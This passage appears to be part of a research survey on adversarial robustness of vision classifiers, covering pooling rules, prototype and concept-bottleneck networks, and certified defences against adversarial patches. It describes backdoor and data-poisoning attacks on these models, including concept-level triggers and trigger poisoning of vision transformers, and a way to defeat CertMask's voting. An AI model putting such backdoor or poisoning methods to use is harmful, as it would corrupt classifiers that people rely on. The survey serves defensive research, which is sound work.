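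Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) give a reason to expect some benefit from the mean in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They study the gradient, which measures how strongly the output reacts to tiny changes in the pixels. For a unit with m inputs, standard random starting weights have a typical size of 1/√m, whereas averaging gives each input a smaller weight of 1/m. They prove that, before training, layers that average over a₁, a₂, … values divide the size of the gradient by √(a₁a₂…).

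They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20 networks per design. Each network had three pooling steps, each over four values, so the theorem predicts gradients eight times smaller with averaging than with strided convolutions (filters that shrink the grid by skipping positions). Clean accuracy was almost the same for all designs. Networks with averaging were more robust than those with max pooling or strided convolutions, but less so than predicted, because their gradients grew about tenfold during training. All the designs took the mean over the final grid, so the experiment doesn't test a last step that responds to a matching part anywhere in the grid.

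Matoba, Dimitriadis and Fleuret (2022), in *The Theoretical Expressiveness of Maxpooling*, found that max pooling made CIFAR-10 classifiers more robust to the one-step attack than strided convolutions followed by a simple nonlinearity did. This seems to conflict with the other results, but it is compatible with them because the study did not test the mean.

Their explanation is that a feature after max pooling changes only if the largest value does, while a convolution passes on a change to any input. But a convolutional version with larger filters matched max pooling, using more than twice as many parameters.

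### What theorems about noise predict

Two of the studies back the mean with theorems, both about random noise. Xu and colleagues assume that noise changes each of n cells independently, by an amount between a and b that averages zero. The pooled score then moves by γ or more with a probability of at most p if

mean: 2 exp(−2nγ² / (b − a)²) ≤ p

maximum: (b − a) √(log √(2n)) / γ ≤ p.

For 49 cells and a probability of 5 per cent, the first condition guarantees that the mean moves by less than about 0.19 times (b − a). The second guarantees only that the maximum moves by less than 30 times (b − a), which tells us nothing new because no cell, and so no maximum, can change by more than b − a. The proof for the maximum relies on a much cruder inequality than the proof for the mean, so the rules differ less than the formulas suggest.

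Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, compare the mean and maximum of k cells after adding independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each cell's value. The mean stays correct on average, and its error has a standard deviation of σ/√k, or σ/7 for 49 cells. The maximum tends to be too high. If all 49 cells hold the same value, noise raises the maximum by about 2.2σ on average, because the largest of 49 random errors is nearly always positive. If one cell's value is far above the others, the maximum has the same error as that cell, with standard deviation σ.

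A smaller error doesn't always make a part easier to detect, though. Suppose a beak raises one cell by 5σ and leaves the other 48 unchanged. The mean rises by 0.10σ, which is less than its own noise of 0.14σ, so the beak is practically undetectable. The maximum rises from about 2.2σ to about 5σ, which is easy to detect. When the evidence fills the whole grid, the mean measures it with a seventh of the noise in a single cell. The theorem therefore supports using the mean for spread-out evidence, but a model that looks for small parts may lose more signal than noise by averaging.

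The theorem also covers deliberate changes. If an attacker must keep the square root of the summed squared changes within a limit, the mean of 49 cells can move by at most a seventh of that limit, while the maximum can move by all of it. But if the limit applies to each cell separately, both can move by the full limit. Small-perturbation attacks usually limit each pixel separately. That doesn't correspond directly to a limit on each cell, but it may help explain why the measured gaps are so modest.

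Kim and colleagues also used random noise in their experiments. They replaced max pooling with mean pooling in an early step of a ResNet-50 and trained it on five image datasets. On noisy photographs, accuracy rose from 27.3 to 43.1 per cent for aircraft and from 42.2 to 51.2 per cent for cars. On the dataset of 200 bird species, the standard test for prototype networks, it rose from 26.1 to 26.8 per cent, a gain smaller than the variation between training runs.

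### Prototypes and other classifiers on the same encoder

Researchers can keep the type of encoder and change the whole classifier behind it instead of changing the pooling. Nakka and Salzmann compared ProtoPNet against attentional pooling, which sums over the grid with learned weights, and against their own network. That network pushes apart the features that distinguish the species and reduces the influence of uninformative regions.

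They conclude that small perturbations fool bird species classifiers largely because the features of different species lie close together. Separating the features improved robustness considerably, sometimes at least as much as adversarial training did, without training on attacked images. If they are right, the main problem is how the encoder arranges its features, and this problem would affect classifiers whether or not they take a maximum.

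Results like this need some caution because a defence can look strong by depriving the attack of a useful gradient, as the sum probably did for Ennadir and colleagues. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that other researchers broke a series of such defences in 2018 by approximating the missing gradients. Separated features may be a real improvement, but an attack designed against them would be a better test.

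In *Robust Text Classification*, Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2024) compared the same language models with and without prototypes. Each prototype stands for a typical example of a class, so the model doesn't search a text for one matching part as existential evidence. The versions with prototypes were more robust both to attacks aimed at the model under test and to fixed sets of altered texts.

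So comparing an input with stored examples isn't a weakness in itself, at least for text. The benefit depended on training, and prototypes that gathered their examples into tighter clusters were less robust. This doesn't contradict Nakka and Salzmann, who moved different classes apart, because classes can be separated without making each one more compact.

### A patch against mean pooling

All the comparisons so far use noise or small perturbations, but the rule should matter most against an optimised patch. No published study appears to have optimised a patch against a prototype network, so there is no matched patch test of the maximum against the mean.

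The closest evidence comes from an ordinary network with mean pooling. When Xiang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a patch covering 3 per cent of the pixels, the network misclassified 99.9 per cent of the images. Mean pooling by itself gives almost no protection against a patch of this size.

Most of the network's cells favour a wrong class even on clean images. The network usually still classifies these images correctly because the informative cells have larger scores. A patch exploits this reliance on large scores by producing even larger ones for a wrong class.

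A success rate of 99.9 per cent also leaves almost no room for another rule to do worse, so we would learn nothing about max pooling if the same attack on a ResNet-50 that used it reached 100 per cent. A useful comparison would use much smaller patches or record how large a patch each version withstands. It would also help to limit the cell scores in both versions, since PIP-Net limits them and ResNet-50 does not.

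### Adding and removing named concepts

Concept bottleneck models provide another comparison for the existential rule, which makes a part easier to add than to remove. The bird model of Koh and colleagues averages over its final grid and has one output for each concept. An attacker adds or removes "red beak" by pushing its output across a threshold. Either direction may be easier for a given image, depending on how far the output is from the threshold, but averaging itself doesn't make either one easier.

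Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, used small perturbations to make such models detect concepts that the image doesn't contain, miss concepts that it does, or both at once, while the predicted class stayed the same. The user then sees a correct label with a false list of reasons, much as in the head-on-stomach attack on ProtoPNet. These attacks work even though the models have no rule that looks for one matching region.

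Success rates for introducing and erasing concepts would be hard to compare even on one model. Most of the 112 bird attributes are absent from any given bird, so an attacker who may introduce any concept has many more candidates than one who has to erase a concept that is present. This alone could make introducing concepts succeed more often. To use that difference as evidence about pooling, researchers would have to fix the concept in advance and start from images at a similar distance from the threshold.

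There are known backdoor attacks on concept bottleneck models, although Baniecki and Biecek hoped that named concepts would make a backdoor easier to notice. Lai, Yang and colleagues published one such attack in October 2024 in the paper *CAT*, short for "concept-level backdoor attacks".

The trigger in this attack is a combination of concept values rather than a patch of pixels. During training, the attacker links this combination to a target class. A more elaborate version chooses concepts by how strongly they correlate with that class, which makes the trigger more effective and harder to notice. Accuracy on inputs without the trigger stays high.

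Someone who inspects the concepts of a triggered image would see only ordinary names, such as wing colours and beak shapes. Each could be plausible on its own, and only the combination is suspicious. The names help less than one might hope because the backdoor is in the step from concepts to class. This attacker still has to make the model predict the right combination for a new image, which may be harder than adding a sticker.

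### Triggers that work anywhere in a vision transformer

Vision transformers can learn triggers that work wherever they appear. Such triggers seem typical of max pooling, which ignores position, but a standard vision transformer classifies from its class token rather than from the best match on a grid. In *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) planted triggers by poisoning a small part of the training data.

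Attention can let a network learn to react to one region without a designer building in that rule. Each token collects information from the others in a weighted average, and a softmax sets the weights. If one of 197 tokens has an attention score 10 points above all the others, it receives about 99 per cent of the weight. The average then behaves almost like a maximum for that image, and this can happen wherever the token sits.

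Subramanya and colleagues also found that explanation methods highlighted the trigger in transformers but not in convolutional networks. They used this finding to build a defence that covers the highlighted region before the model classifies the image again, which greatly lowered the attack success rate. Their attacker did not try to hide the trigger from the explanation, whereas Baniecki and Biecek's did with PIP-Net, so the defence might do much worse against a disguised backdoor.

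## Certified defences against adversarial patches

Some of the best-understood defences against stickers use BagNet, which Brendel and Bethge built to be interpretable. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that security researchers later adopted it as a building block. BagNet examines an image in small squares, and a sticker can affect only the squares it overlaps, so local evidence can help the defender if the model combines it in the right way.

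A certified defence includes a check that tries to prove, for a particular image, that no patch of a stated size could change the model's answer, whatever the patch shows and wherever it sits. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that pass this check. If it is 62 per cent, no attacker within the stated limits can push accuracy on the test set below 62 per cent, even with full knowledge of the model and the defence. The model may still withstand every real attack on an image that fails the check, so its true accuracy under attack is usually higher.

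Researchers turned to proofs because earlier defences kept failing. In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) report that two early methods for neutralising suspicious regions of an image failed once the attacker knew about them. Chiang and colleagues, who broke those methods, published the first certified patch defence in 2020. It tracked the lowest and highest values each unit of the network could take under attack. Training took so much computation that the defence worked only for small networks and tiny images. On CIFAR-10, with a patch covering 2.4 per cent of the image, clean accuracy was 47.8 per cent and certified accuracy was 30.8 per cent.

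### The two steps of the proof

Most later defences combine a small receptive field with a robust way of adding up the evidence. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) lists clipping, masking and majority voting as the usual ways of adding it up.

The first step is to count the cells that a patch can reach, using the conversion from pixels to cells given earlier. A BagNet whose receptive fields are 17 pixels wide and start 8 pixels apart has a grid of 26 by 26 cells on a 224-pixel image. A sticker 32 pixels wide, about 2 per cent of the image, reaches at most six cells in each direction, or 36 of 676. With fields 33 pixels wide, it reaches up to 64 of 576, and in a ResNet-50 it can reach every cell.

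The second step limits how much those cells can change the answer, and the first step proves nothing without it. Xiang and colleagues list a certified accuracy of zero for undefended BagNets, the same as for an undefended ResNet-50. BagNet gets zero because it averages its scores without limiting them.

Metzen and Yatsura give two versions of the second step for scores of 0 or 1. Suppose a patch can reach 36 cells and the right class leads its closest rival by 60 cells in total. The quick version allows for the attacker turning a lead of 1 into a deficit of 1 in every reachable cell. That would reduce the total lead by 72, so this image fails. The more exact version, the position-by-position test given earlier, subtracts only the lead that the 36 cells actually hold. If that is at most 20 wherever the patch is placed, a lead of at least 40 remains in the other cells. The attacker can create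 a deficit of at most 36, so the image passes. Metzen and Yatsura found that the more exact version typically raises certified accuracy by about 3 points for the same model.

Neither check depends on the model's weights. The proof holds however the model was trained, as long as we know which cells a patch can reach and every score stays between 0 and 1.

### Four defences that rely on local evidence

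Clipped BagNet, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, is the simplest of these defences. It takes a trained BagNet and clips each cell's scores before averaging them, as in the earlier clipped-mean example. On ImageNet, it has a clean accuracy of 49.5 per cent but certifies only 7.1 per cent of images against a patch covering 2 per cent of the image. One likely reason is that the network is trained without clipping. Metzen and Yatsura note that the clipping is added afterwards and needs careful tuning. If the network relies on a few very high scores, clipping them removes much of the top class's lead over the others.

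De-randomised smoothing, by Levine and Feizi (2020), gets its small receptive field by showing a classifier one small region of the image at a time, with the rest blanked out. The classifier's prediction for each region counts as a vote. Suppose the regions are vertical bands 19 pixels wide, one starting at each of the 224 pixel columns and wrapping around at the edge. A sticker 32 pixels wide overlaps 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 bands. In each of those bands, it can switch a vote from the leading class to a rival, reducing the lead by two, so a lead of more than 100 votes is safe.

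Almost any network can supply the votes, since the cropping keeps the evidence local, but it has to run once for every view. In the PatchCleanser study this took 4.7 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 12 milliseconds for Clipped BagNet. The method's certified accuracy against a 2 per cent patch was 14.0 per cent. Later versions that replaced the original network with a vision transformer did much better, and one of them, ViP (Li, Zhang and Xie, 2022), has a certified accuracy of 40.4 per cent.

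PatchGuard, the defence for which Xiang and colleagues ran their ResNet-50 case study, tries to find the altered cells and leave them out. It looks for a window, about as large as the area that a patch can affect, with abnormally high evidence for one class. It masks this window and adds up the evidence from the remaining cells. Very high scores in a few cells could swing the total, but PatchGuard would detect and remove them. Modest scores can go undetected, but a few of them can't outweigh several hundred unaltered cells. The proof establishes the most that an attacker can gain in either case. The defence sometimes masks unaltered cells by mistake, but Xiang and colleagues found that removing a few features from a clean image seldom changes the answer.

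This dilemma depends on the real evidence being spread out. Under an existential rule, real evidence can be as concentrated as an attack. In a model that looks for one beak, for example, the real beak is also a small window with unusually high evidence, so a defence like PatchGuard might well remove it.

Metzen and Yatsura's BagCert trains its network from the start to be certifiable. The network resembles BagNet, but a step function turns every score into 0 or 1, so no cell can dominate. Because a step function gives no useful gradient for training, Metzen and Yatsura replace it with a smooth curve when they compute the gradient. Their loss rewards making the correct class's lead wide enough to pass the certification check. On CIFAR-10, BagCert certified 60 per cent of images against a patch covering 2.4 per cent of the image, and took only 43 seconds for all 10,000 test images. On ImageNet,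 it certified 22.7 per cent against a 2 per cent patch, slightly below PatchGuard's 26.0 per cent.

Even the best of these four original defences lost too much accuracy on images without patches for most uses. PatchGuard classified 54.6 per cent of clean ImageNet images correctly, compared with 80 per cent or more for ordinary networks.

### Hiding parts of the image from any classifier

PatchCleanser does not use a small receptive field. If a mask covers the whole patch, the classifier gets the same input as it would if that mask were placed on a clean image. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the method tries a set of masks chosen so that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it is. For a 32-pixel patch and six masks in each direction, its formulas give 36 masks, each 64 pixels wide and at most 33 pixels from the next.

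The method works in two rounds:

1. It classifies the 36 copies of the image with one mask each. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer.
2. If they disagree, it takes each copy whose answer differs from the majority and adds every mask in the set as a second mask. If the answer never changes, it returns that answer. If no copy passes this test, it returns the majority answer from the first round.

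The theorem guarantees that this procedure always returns the right label if the classifier is right on every version of the clean image with two masks. With 36 masks there are 630 pairs of different masks, plus 36 cases in which both masks coincide, so the classifier has to be right on all 666 masked images.

To see why, call the mask that hides the sticker M. The copy with M gives the right answer, so the first-round answers can't all be the same wrong one. If a copy with some other mask gives a wrong answer and reaches the second round, one of its second masks is M. This hides the sticker and brings back the right answer, so the answers disagree and the method rejects that copy. If the majority answer is wrong, the copy with M is in the minority. It passes the second round because all its two-mask versions give the right answer, and the method returns that answer.

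With a vision transformer, PatchCleanser certified 62.1 per cent of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2 per cent of the image. Clean accuracy was 83.9 per cent, compared with 84.8 per cent for the same transformer without a defence. The guarantee does not depend on how the classifier forms or combines its evidence. The method is slow, taking about 0.67 seconds per image. A version with fewer, larger masks took 0.08 seconds but certified 44.3 per cent of images.

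PatchCURE applies the masks inside the network. The early layers have small receptive fields and run once. The masks then cover cells of the resulting feature grid, and only the later layers have to run again for each mask. If the masks are applied at the very end, only an average and a linear classifier have to be recomputed, which takes almost no compute.

For the fastest version of their defence, Xiang and colleagues changed a vision transformer so that tokens exchange information only within small groups. Each group covers a vertical strip 32 pixels wide, so a 32-pixel sticker can touch two strips, which contain 56 of the 196 tokens. This version certified 44.2 per cent of images at 190 images per second, about the speed of an undefended transformer. The most robust version certified 61.6 per cent but processed only two images per second.

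They also applied the same masks to BagNet, which is the most relevant result for interpretable models:

| BagNet's receptive field | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, with masks | Certified accuracy, 2% patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 pixels | 67.3% | 65.4% | 44.1% |
| 33 pixels | 73.0% | 70.8% | 42.2% |
| 45 pixels | 74.7% | 72.4% | 34.9% |

The masked BagNet still averages over small squares, leaving out those under the masks, so people can still trace its answer. The defence lowers clean accuracy by about 2 points and raises certified accuracy from zero to as much as 44 per cent. PatchGuard reached a certified accuracy of 26.0 per cent with a similar network. Some of the improvement over PatchGuard must come from newer training methods, which included random masks on the features. Widening the receptive field improves accuracy on clean images but weakens the guarantee, because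 the same sticker reaches more cells.

### Raising an alarm instead of giving the answer

*PatchCensor* (2021) distinguishes between certified recovery, which guarantees the right answer on an attacked image, and certified detection, which guarantees that the system detects the attack. All the figures so far are for recovery. Detection is easier to prove because it only requires the classifier to give the right answer on the clean image with any one of the masks applied. If a sticker then causes a wrong answer, the prediction for the copy with the sticker hidden will differ, and the system raises an alarm.

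ViP can certify either detection or recovery. With a patch covering 2 per cent of the image, it certifies 74.6 per cent of ImageNet images for detection but only 40.4 per cent for recovery. Minority Reports, an earlier detection method, reaches 74.3 per cent with a vision transformer. However, an attacker can trigger a detection alarm at will. That may be acceptable at a checkpoint where a guard can take a second look, but less so in a driverless car.

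Until recently, detection methods could not certify an image if any masked copy of it gave a wrong answer. Suppose a mask over a sparrow's head makes the classifier answer "cardinal". An attacker can put a sticker on the head that makes the classifier answer "cardinal" on every other copy too. The answers then all agree, so the method raises no alarm.

*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) closes much of this gap with a method called HiCert, which raises an alarm if the classifier gives any masked copy a different label or has low confidence in its label. In the example, the classifier may have labelled the copy with the masked head "cardinal" with little confidence. The sticker can't change this because the mask covers the sticker, so the alarm still goes off.

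On ImageNet with a 2 per cent patch, HiCert reduced the difference between clean and certified accuracy to 0.1 points, from 9.1 for ViP. The undefended transformer in the PatchCURE study has an accuracy of 83.7 per cent, 9.1 points above ViP's 74.6, so HiCert's certified accuracy is probably a little over 83 per cent. Zhou and colleagues accept that such a strict system may also flag more harmless images, and the guarantee does not limit the number of false alarms.

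A local model can also act as a guard for a more accurate one. DetectorGuard protects object detectors against patches that make an object disappear from the output. A robust classifier with small receptive fields estimates where objects of any kind are. If it finds one where the main detector detects nothing, the system raises an alarm. If the guard misses an object, the system keeps the main detector's output, so the guard's low accuracy does little harm. Xiang and Mittal report that performance on clean images falls by less than 1 per cent.

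### Certifying an image that may already carry a sticker

Certified accuracy is measured on clean test images with known labels. A system in use receives unlabelled images, some of which may already carry a sticker. PatchCleanser might classify such an image correctly, but it can't guarantee that answer to the user. Its certificate requires the model to give every masked copy the same label as the unmasked image. On a successfully attacked image, the copy with the sticker hidden gets a different label, so the check always fails.

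*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei et al., 2026) solves this by using up to four masks. If every copy with two masks gets the same answer as the unmasked image, MRCert treats the image as clean. Otherwise, it looks for a first mask after which adding two more never changes the answer, and treats this as a sign that the first mask covers a sticker. It certifies that answer if it also stays the same whenever three more masks are added to the first.

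To test this, they attacked 500 ImageNet images with patches 16 pixels wide. Among the images on which the attack fooled the undefended classifier, MRCert returned and certified the right answer for 35.1 per cent, and PatchCURE did for none. With 32-pixel patches, MRCert's share fell to 24.8 per cent. The certificates reduced accuracy somewhat. On the images with 32-pixel patches, MRCert gave the right answer, certified or not, for 49.0 per cent, compared with 62.2 per cent for PatchCURE.

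### The best current figures

The table compares the main ImageNet results against one square patch placed anywhere in the image. The figures from before 2025 are mostly of historical interest, but PatchCleanser's and PatchCURE's remain close to the best for recovery. Clean accuracy is for the version configured for a 2 per cent patch. For the two methods that raise an alarm, a false alarm on a clean image counts as an error.

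| Method | Year | Guarantee | Clean | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 2020 | Right answer | 49.5% | 13.4% | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| De-randomised smoothing | 2020 | Right answer | 44.4% | 17.7% | 14.0% | 11.2% |
| PatchGuard | 2020 | Right answer | 54.6% | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% |
| BagCert | 2021 | Right answer | 45.3% | 27.8% | 22.7% | 18.0% |
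| PatchCleanser | 2021 | Right answer | 83.9% | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| Minority Reports (transformer) | 2021 | Alarm | 74.3% | – | 74.3% | – |
| ViP | 2022 | Alarm | 74.6% | – | 74.6% | – |
| PatchCURE, fastest | 2023 | Right answer | 78.3% | – | 44.2% | – |
| PatchCURE, most robust | 2023 | Right answer | 82.5% | – | 61.6% | – |
| MSGreedyCutout | by 2025 | Right answer | 82.4% | – | 64.9% | – |
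| CertMask | 2025 | Disputable | 84.5% | 77.6% | 75.5% | 74.0% |
| MRCert | 2026 | Right answer | 81.3% | – | 39.5% | – |

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) has the highest certified figure in the table. It uses a single round of masks, placed so that exactly six of them cover any possible sticker. If all the masked copies give the same answer, CertMask returns it. If they differ and some class has exactly six votes, it returns that class, on the reasoning that those votes come from the six copies with the sticker hidden. Otherwise it returns the majority answer.

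The study's theorems prove that enough masks cover the sticker, but not that the vote then produces the right answer, and an attacker seems able to defeat the vote. By the study's formula, a 2 per cent patch and masks 48 pixels wide require 1,176 masked copies. Suppose the six copies that hide the sticker answer "sparrow". In the worst case, the attacker controls the other 1,170. If they leave one of these at "sparrow" and turn the rest to "cardinal", "sparrow" has seven votes. No class then has exactly six, so the defence returns the majority answer, "cardinal".

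It is therefore doubtful that 75.5 per cent is a recovery figure. It is close to the 74 to 75 per cent that earlier methods certify for detection. In another test, with a 3 per cent patch, CertMask certified 78.6 per cent of images both when only one mask covered each position and when the same masks were repeated six times. We would expect this if the check tests whether the classifier is right under each mask applied alone to the clean image, which is enough to guarantee an alarm but not the right answer.

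Excluding CertMask, the best recovery figure is 64.9 per cent, only about 3 points higher than PatchCleanser's. It was achieved by MSGreedyCutout, which Lyu and colleagues describe as the strongest earlier transformer-based defence. HiCert made a larger advance in detection, and MRCert can certify images that PatchCleanser and PatchCURE can't, though its certified accuracy on clean images is lower.

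### What carries over to prototype networks

No published certified patch defence appears to be built on prototypes. A standard ProtoPNet or PIP-Net has neither a small receptive field nor a robust way of combining scores.

The receptive field looks easier to change. A prototype network could use BagNet as its encoder, but it would be less accurate. With modern training, BagNet with 17-pixel fields gets 67.3 per cent on ImageNet and a ResNet-50 gets 80.1. The boxes in the explanations would be more faithful, because a box of 17 by 17 pixels would contain everything that could have influenced the match.

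The pooling rule is harder to fix. Suppose a patch can reach at most K cells. The network could use the (K + 1)-th highest similarity instead of the highest. At least one of the top K + 1 cells must then be unaltered, so the attacker can't push the score above the highest similarity in the clean image. But a real part would now have to match at least K + 1 cells to count, and 2K + 1 to still count after an attacker erases K of the matches. With the 36 cells from the BagNet example, that is 73 cells, or an area nearly 70 pixels wide, which is larger than most beaks.

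No rule can avoid this conflict entirely, because a network that must detect a beak anywhere in the image must also detect a printed one. A proof can therefore guarantee only that a sticker won't change the predicted class, not that it won't forge a part. Even that guarantee requires enough evidence for the correct class outside the sticker's reach. In PIP-Net, a sticker that affects 36 cells could in theory supply every part of a rival class, so the visible parts of the correct class would have to outweigh all of the rival's prototypes combined. Few photographs are likely to meet this condition.

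PatchCleanser can avoid both problems because it works with any classifier. A hospital could apply it to an existing PIP-Net without changing the encoder or the pooling. Certified accuracy would then depend on how well the network classifies images with regions masked out. Two 64-pixel masks can hide up to 16 per cent of the picture, enough to cover a bird's head and part of a wing. The network might still identify the species if it uses several parts in different places, but it would fail if it depended on the beak or mistook the edge of a mask for a part.

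Training on partly covered images could help. For their main results, Xiang and colleagues trained the classifiers behind PatchCleanser on images with large squares removed. Sacha and colleagues found that covering random rectangles during training even improved ProtoPNet's clean accuracy on birds. But nobody seems to have measured the certified accuracy of a prototype network trained this way.

Even then, the certificate would cover only the class. PatchCleanser can return the right label from a copy in which the sticker is still partly visible, and an explanation made from that copy might present the sticker as a beak. A user who relies on the boxes would need a separate guarantee for them.

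### What the certificates assume

The defender has to choose a maximum patch size in advance, and the proof does not cover larger patches. Raising the maximum extends the proof to larger patches but reduces the number of images that can be certified. PatchCleanser certified 46.1 per cent of ImageNet images against patches 64 pixels wide, about 8 per cent of the image, and 20.5 per cent against patches 112 pixels wide, a quarter of the image.

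Certification also depends on the shape and number of patches. On a sample of 500 ImageNet images, PatchCleanser certified 68.2 per cent against a square covering 1 per cent of the image, but only 49.8 per cent against any rectangle of that area. Long, thin patches require long masks, which hide more of the picture. PatchCleanser certified 45.8 per cent against two 1 per cent squares, compared with 63.2 per cent against one 2 per cent square. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, PatchCURE certified no images against two patches 48 pixels wide.

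Stronger guarantees also take more computation. MRCert took 34 hours on one graphics card to certify the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, or about 2.4 seconds each. That is fast enough for a laboratory that reads a few hundred scans a day, but too slow for a camera that has to react within a fraction of a second.

The proofs cover attacks on the input, but they assume nothing about how the model was trained, so they also offer some protection against backdoors. If a backdoored classifier is right on all 666 masked versions of a clean photograph, adding a trigger that fits within the assumed patch size can't change PatchCleanser's answer. The triggers that Baniecki and Biecek planted in PIP-Net were small patches in a corner, so the theorem would apply to them if they fit within that size. On the same condition, it would apply to the calibration patches in the skin photographs. If a photograph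 of a melanoma passes the check, PatchCleanser will still classify it as a melanoma when someone places a patch of the assumed size beside the lesion.

This protection covers only changes confined to a patch. It doesn't cover a trigger spread over the whole image, such as the compression marks that Hoffmann and colleagues used, or the replacement of a bird network's prototypes with pictures of cars. Someone who controls the training could also train the network to fail whenever an image contains a mask. Ordinary accuracy would stay high while certified accuracy collapsed, so a buyer would notice only by running the certification on their own clean, correctly labelled images.

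## Robustness proofs for prototype classifiers

None of the patch certificates described so far uses prototypes. Some researchers argue that prototypes can provide their own proof, because the distances between an input and the stored examples show how far the input is from getting a different label. This is true for very simple classifiers, but ProtoPNet and its successors add an encoder, pooling and a weighted sum, all of which weaken the proof, the encoder by far the most.

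### The margin of a nearest-prototype classifier

In the simplest nearest-prototype classifier, each prototype is a whole image with a class label, and a new image gets the label of the closest prototype. There is no encoder or pooling. The distance is usually Euclidean, the square root of the summed squared differences between pixel values (here on a scale from 0 to 1).

Suppose the closest prototype of the right class is at distance a, the closest prototype of any wrong class is at distance b, and b is larger by a gap g. An attacker now changes the image by a distance t. By the triangle inequality, the distance to the right prototype grows to at most a + t, and the distance to every wrong prototype is still at least b − t. The label therefore stays the same if

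a + t < b − t, which means t < g/2.

With a = 3 and b = 5, no change smaller than 1 can flip the answer. This bound can't be improved in general, because if the image lies on the straight line between the two prototypes, a change of exactly 1 reaches the midpoint. In other positions, the change must be larger. For example, it must be about 1.37 if the two prototypes lie at right angles as seen from the image.

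In a 28-by-28-pixel image of a digit, a change of size 1 could alter every pixel by 0.036 or turn a single pixel from black to white.

Crammer and colleagues introduced this margin in 2002 to study how well such classifiers generalise, and in 2020 Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann showed that it also limits attacks. Calculating the margin requires only distances that the classifier already computes. According to Khan and colleagues, certifying a whole test set this way takes about as long as certifying one CIFAR-10 image with randomized smoothing, a general-purpose method.

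However, pixel distance is a poor measure of what a picture shows. Shifting a bird a few pixels sideways changes most of the pixel values. Even on handwritten digits, nearest-prototype classifiers with two prototypes per class get only about 80 per cent right, while a small neural network gets 98 per cent.

### What an encoder does to the guarantee

With an encoder, a and b become distances between feature vectors. The answer still stays the same if the feature vector moves by less than g/2, but we no longer know how much the image can change before the feature vector moves that far. If the encoder can turn an image change of 0.01 into a feature change of 1, a gap of 2 protects only against image changes smaller than 0.01.

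In *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*, Khalid and Paaßen extend guarantees about feature changes to image changes, using a theorem they call somewhat trivial. Suppose the encoder is Lipschitz continuous around an image, meaning that it stretches distances there by a factor of at most L, and the classifier's answer stays the same for feature changes up to r. Then the answer also stays the same for image changes up to r/L, because a change of that size moves the feature vector by at most L × r/L = r. The theorem works for any classifier with a known margin in feature space, whether or not it uses prototypes.

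A small L doesn't by itself make a classifier more robust. Dividing all of an encoder's outputs by ten divides both L and the gaps between prototypes by ten, so r/L stays the same. Training has to keep the classes apart while limiting L.

Khan and colleagues tried this in a later extension of that work. Computing L exactly is intractable even for two-layer networks, so they encouraged a small L during training. They added random noise to a copy of each training image and penalised the encoder if the feature vectors of the original and the noisy copy were further apart than L times the distance between the two images. They set L to 0.032 and trained the encoder together with a linear classifier. Then they froze the encoder and fitted a linear support vector machine and a nearest-prototype classifier, with one prototype per class, to its output. The prototypes are stored as images and go through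 the encoder like any other input, so people can still look at them.

Under a 40-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.20, this prototype classifier kept about 52.9 per cent accuracy on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, while all three classifiers collapsed on an ordinary encoder. Against a one-step attack, the same prototype classifier kept about 81 per cent at 0.20 and 43 per cent at 0.40, where people may also struggle to read the digits.

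The next table shows the prototype classifier's results on all three datasets. Imagenette is a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, with images shrunk here to 64 pixels. The figures for the change needed come from an attack that searches for the smallest Euclidean change that flips the label.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, ordinary encoder | 97.8% | 79.2% | 76.4% |
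| Clean accuracy, constrained encoder | 98.1% | 76.5% | 67.2% |
| Average change needed, ordinary encoder | 1.57 | 0.194 | 0.387 |
| Average change needed, constrained encoder | 2.93 | 0.194 | 0.414 |
| Noisy pairs stretched by more than 0.032 despite the penalty | 25% | 95% | 55% |

On digits, the constraint nearly doubled the change an attacker needs, without reducing accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it made no difference by this measure, though it helped against the attacks that limit the change to each pixel. On Imagenette, it lowered clean accuracy by nine points, and the gain in robustness was within the noise.

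The last row shows why these are measurements, not certificates. The theorem needs a limit that holds for every possible change, and the encoder broke the chosen limit L on a quarter of the random samples even for digits. Even a rate of zero wouldn't be enough, because an attacker picks the worst direction, which random noise is unlikely to test. The constrained digit encoder stretched its noisy pairs by 0.028 on average. For a linear encoder from 784 pixels to 16 features, the worst stretch is between about 7 and 35 times the average over random directions, which here would be between 0.2 and 1. The radius r/L would then be 6 to 30 times smaller than the one calculated from the chosen L. A real encoder isn't linear, and its worst case could be even higher.

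The theorem also limits the Euclidean size of the whole change, while the attack behind the headline figure limits the change to each pixel. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.20 is a Euclidean change of 5.6, nearly twice the 2.93 that flips an average digit when the attacker can choose how much to change each pixel.

### Do the prototypes themselves help?

The same experiments offer some support for the idea that prototypes add robustness. On the ordinary digit encoder, flipping the prototype classifier's prediction took an average change of 1.57, against 0.91 for both a linear layer and a support vector machine using the same features. The support vector machine is also built for a wide margin, so the margin argument alone doesn't explain why the prototypes did better. On Imagenette, however, the support vector machine on the constrained encoder was the most robust under the multi-step attack.

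Some of the prototype classifier's advantage may come from how it was attacked. Khan and colleagues attacked it through its own training loss and the other two classifiers through a different loss, and the first may produce weaker attacks. They also list the lack of a stronger test as a limitation. When the designers of AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, tried it on 49 published defences, 48 were less robust than reported.

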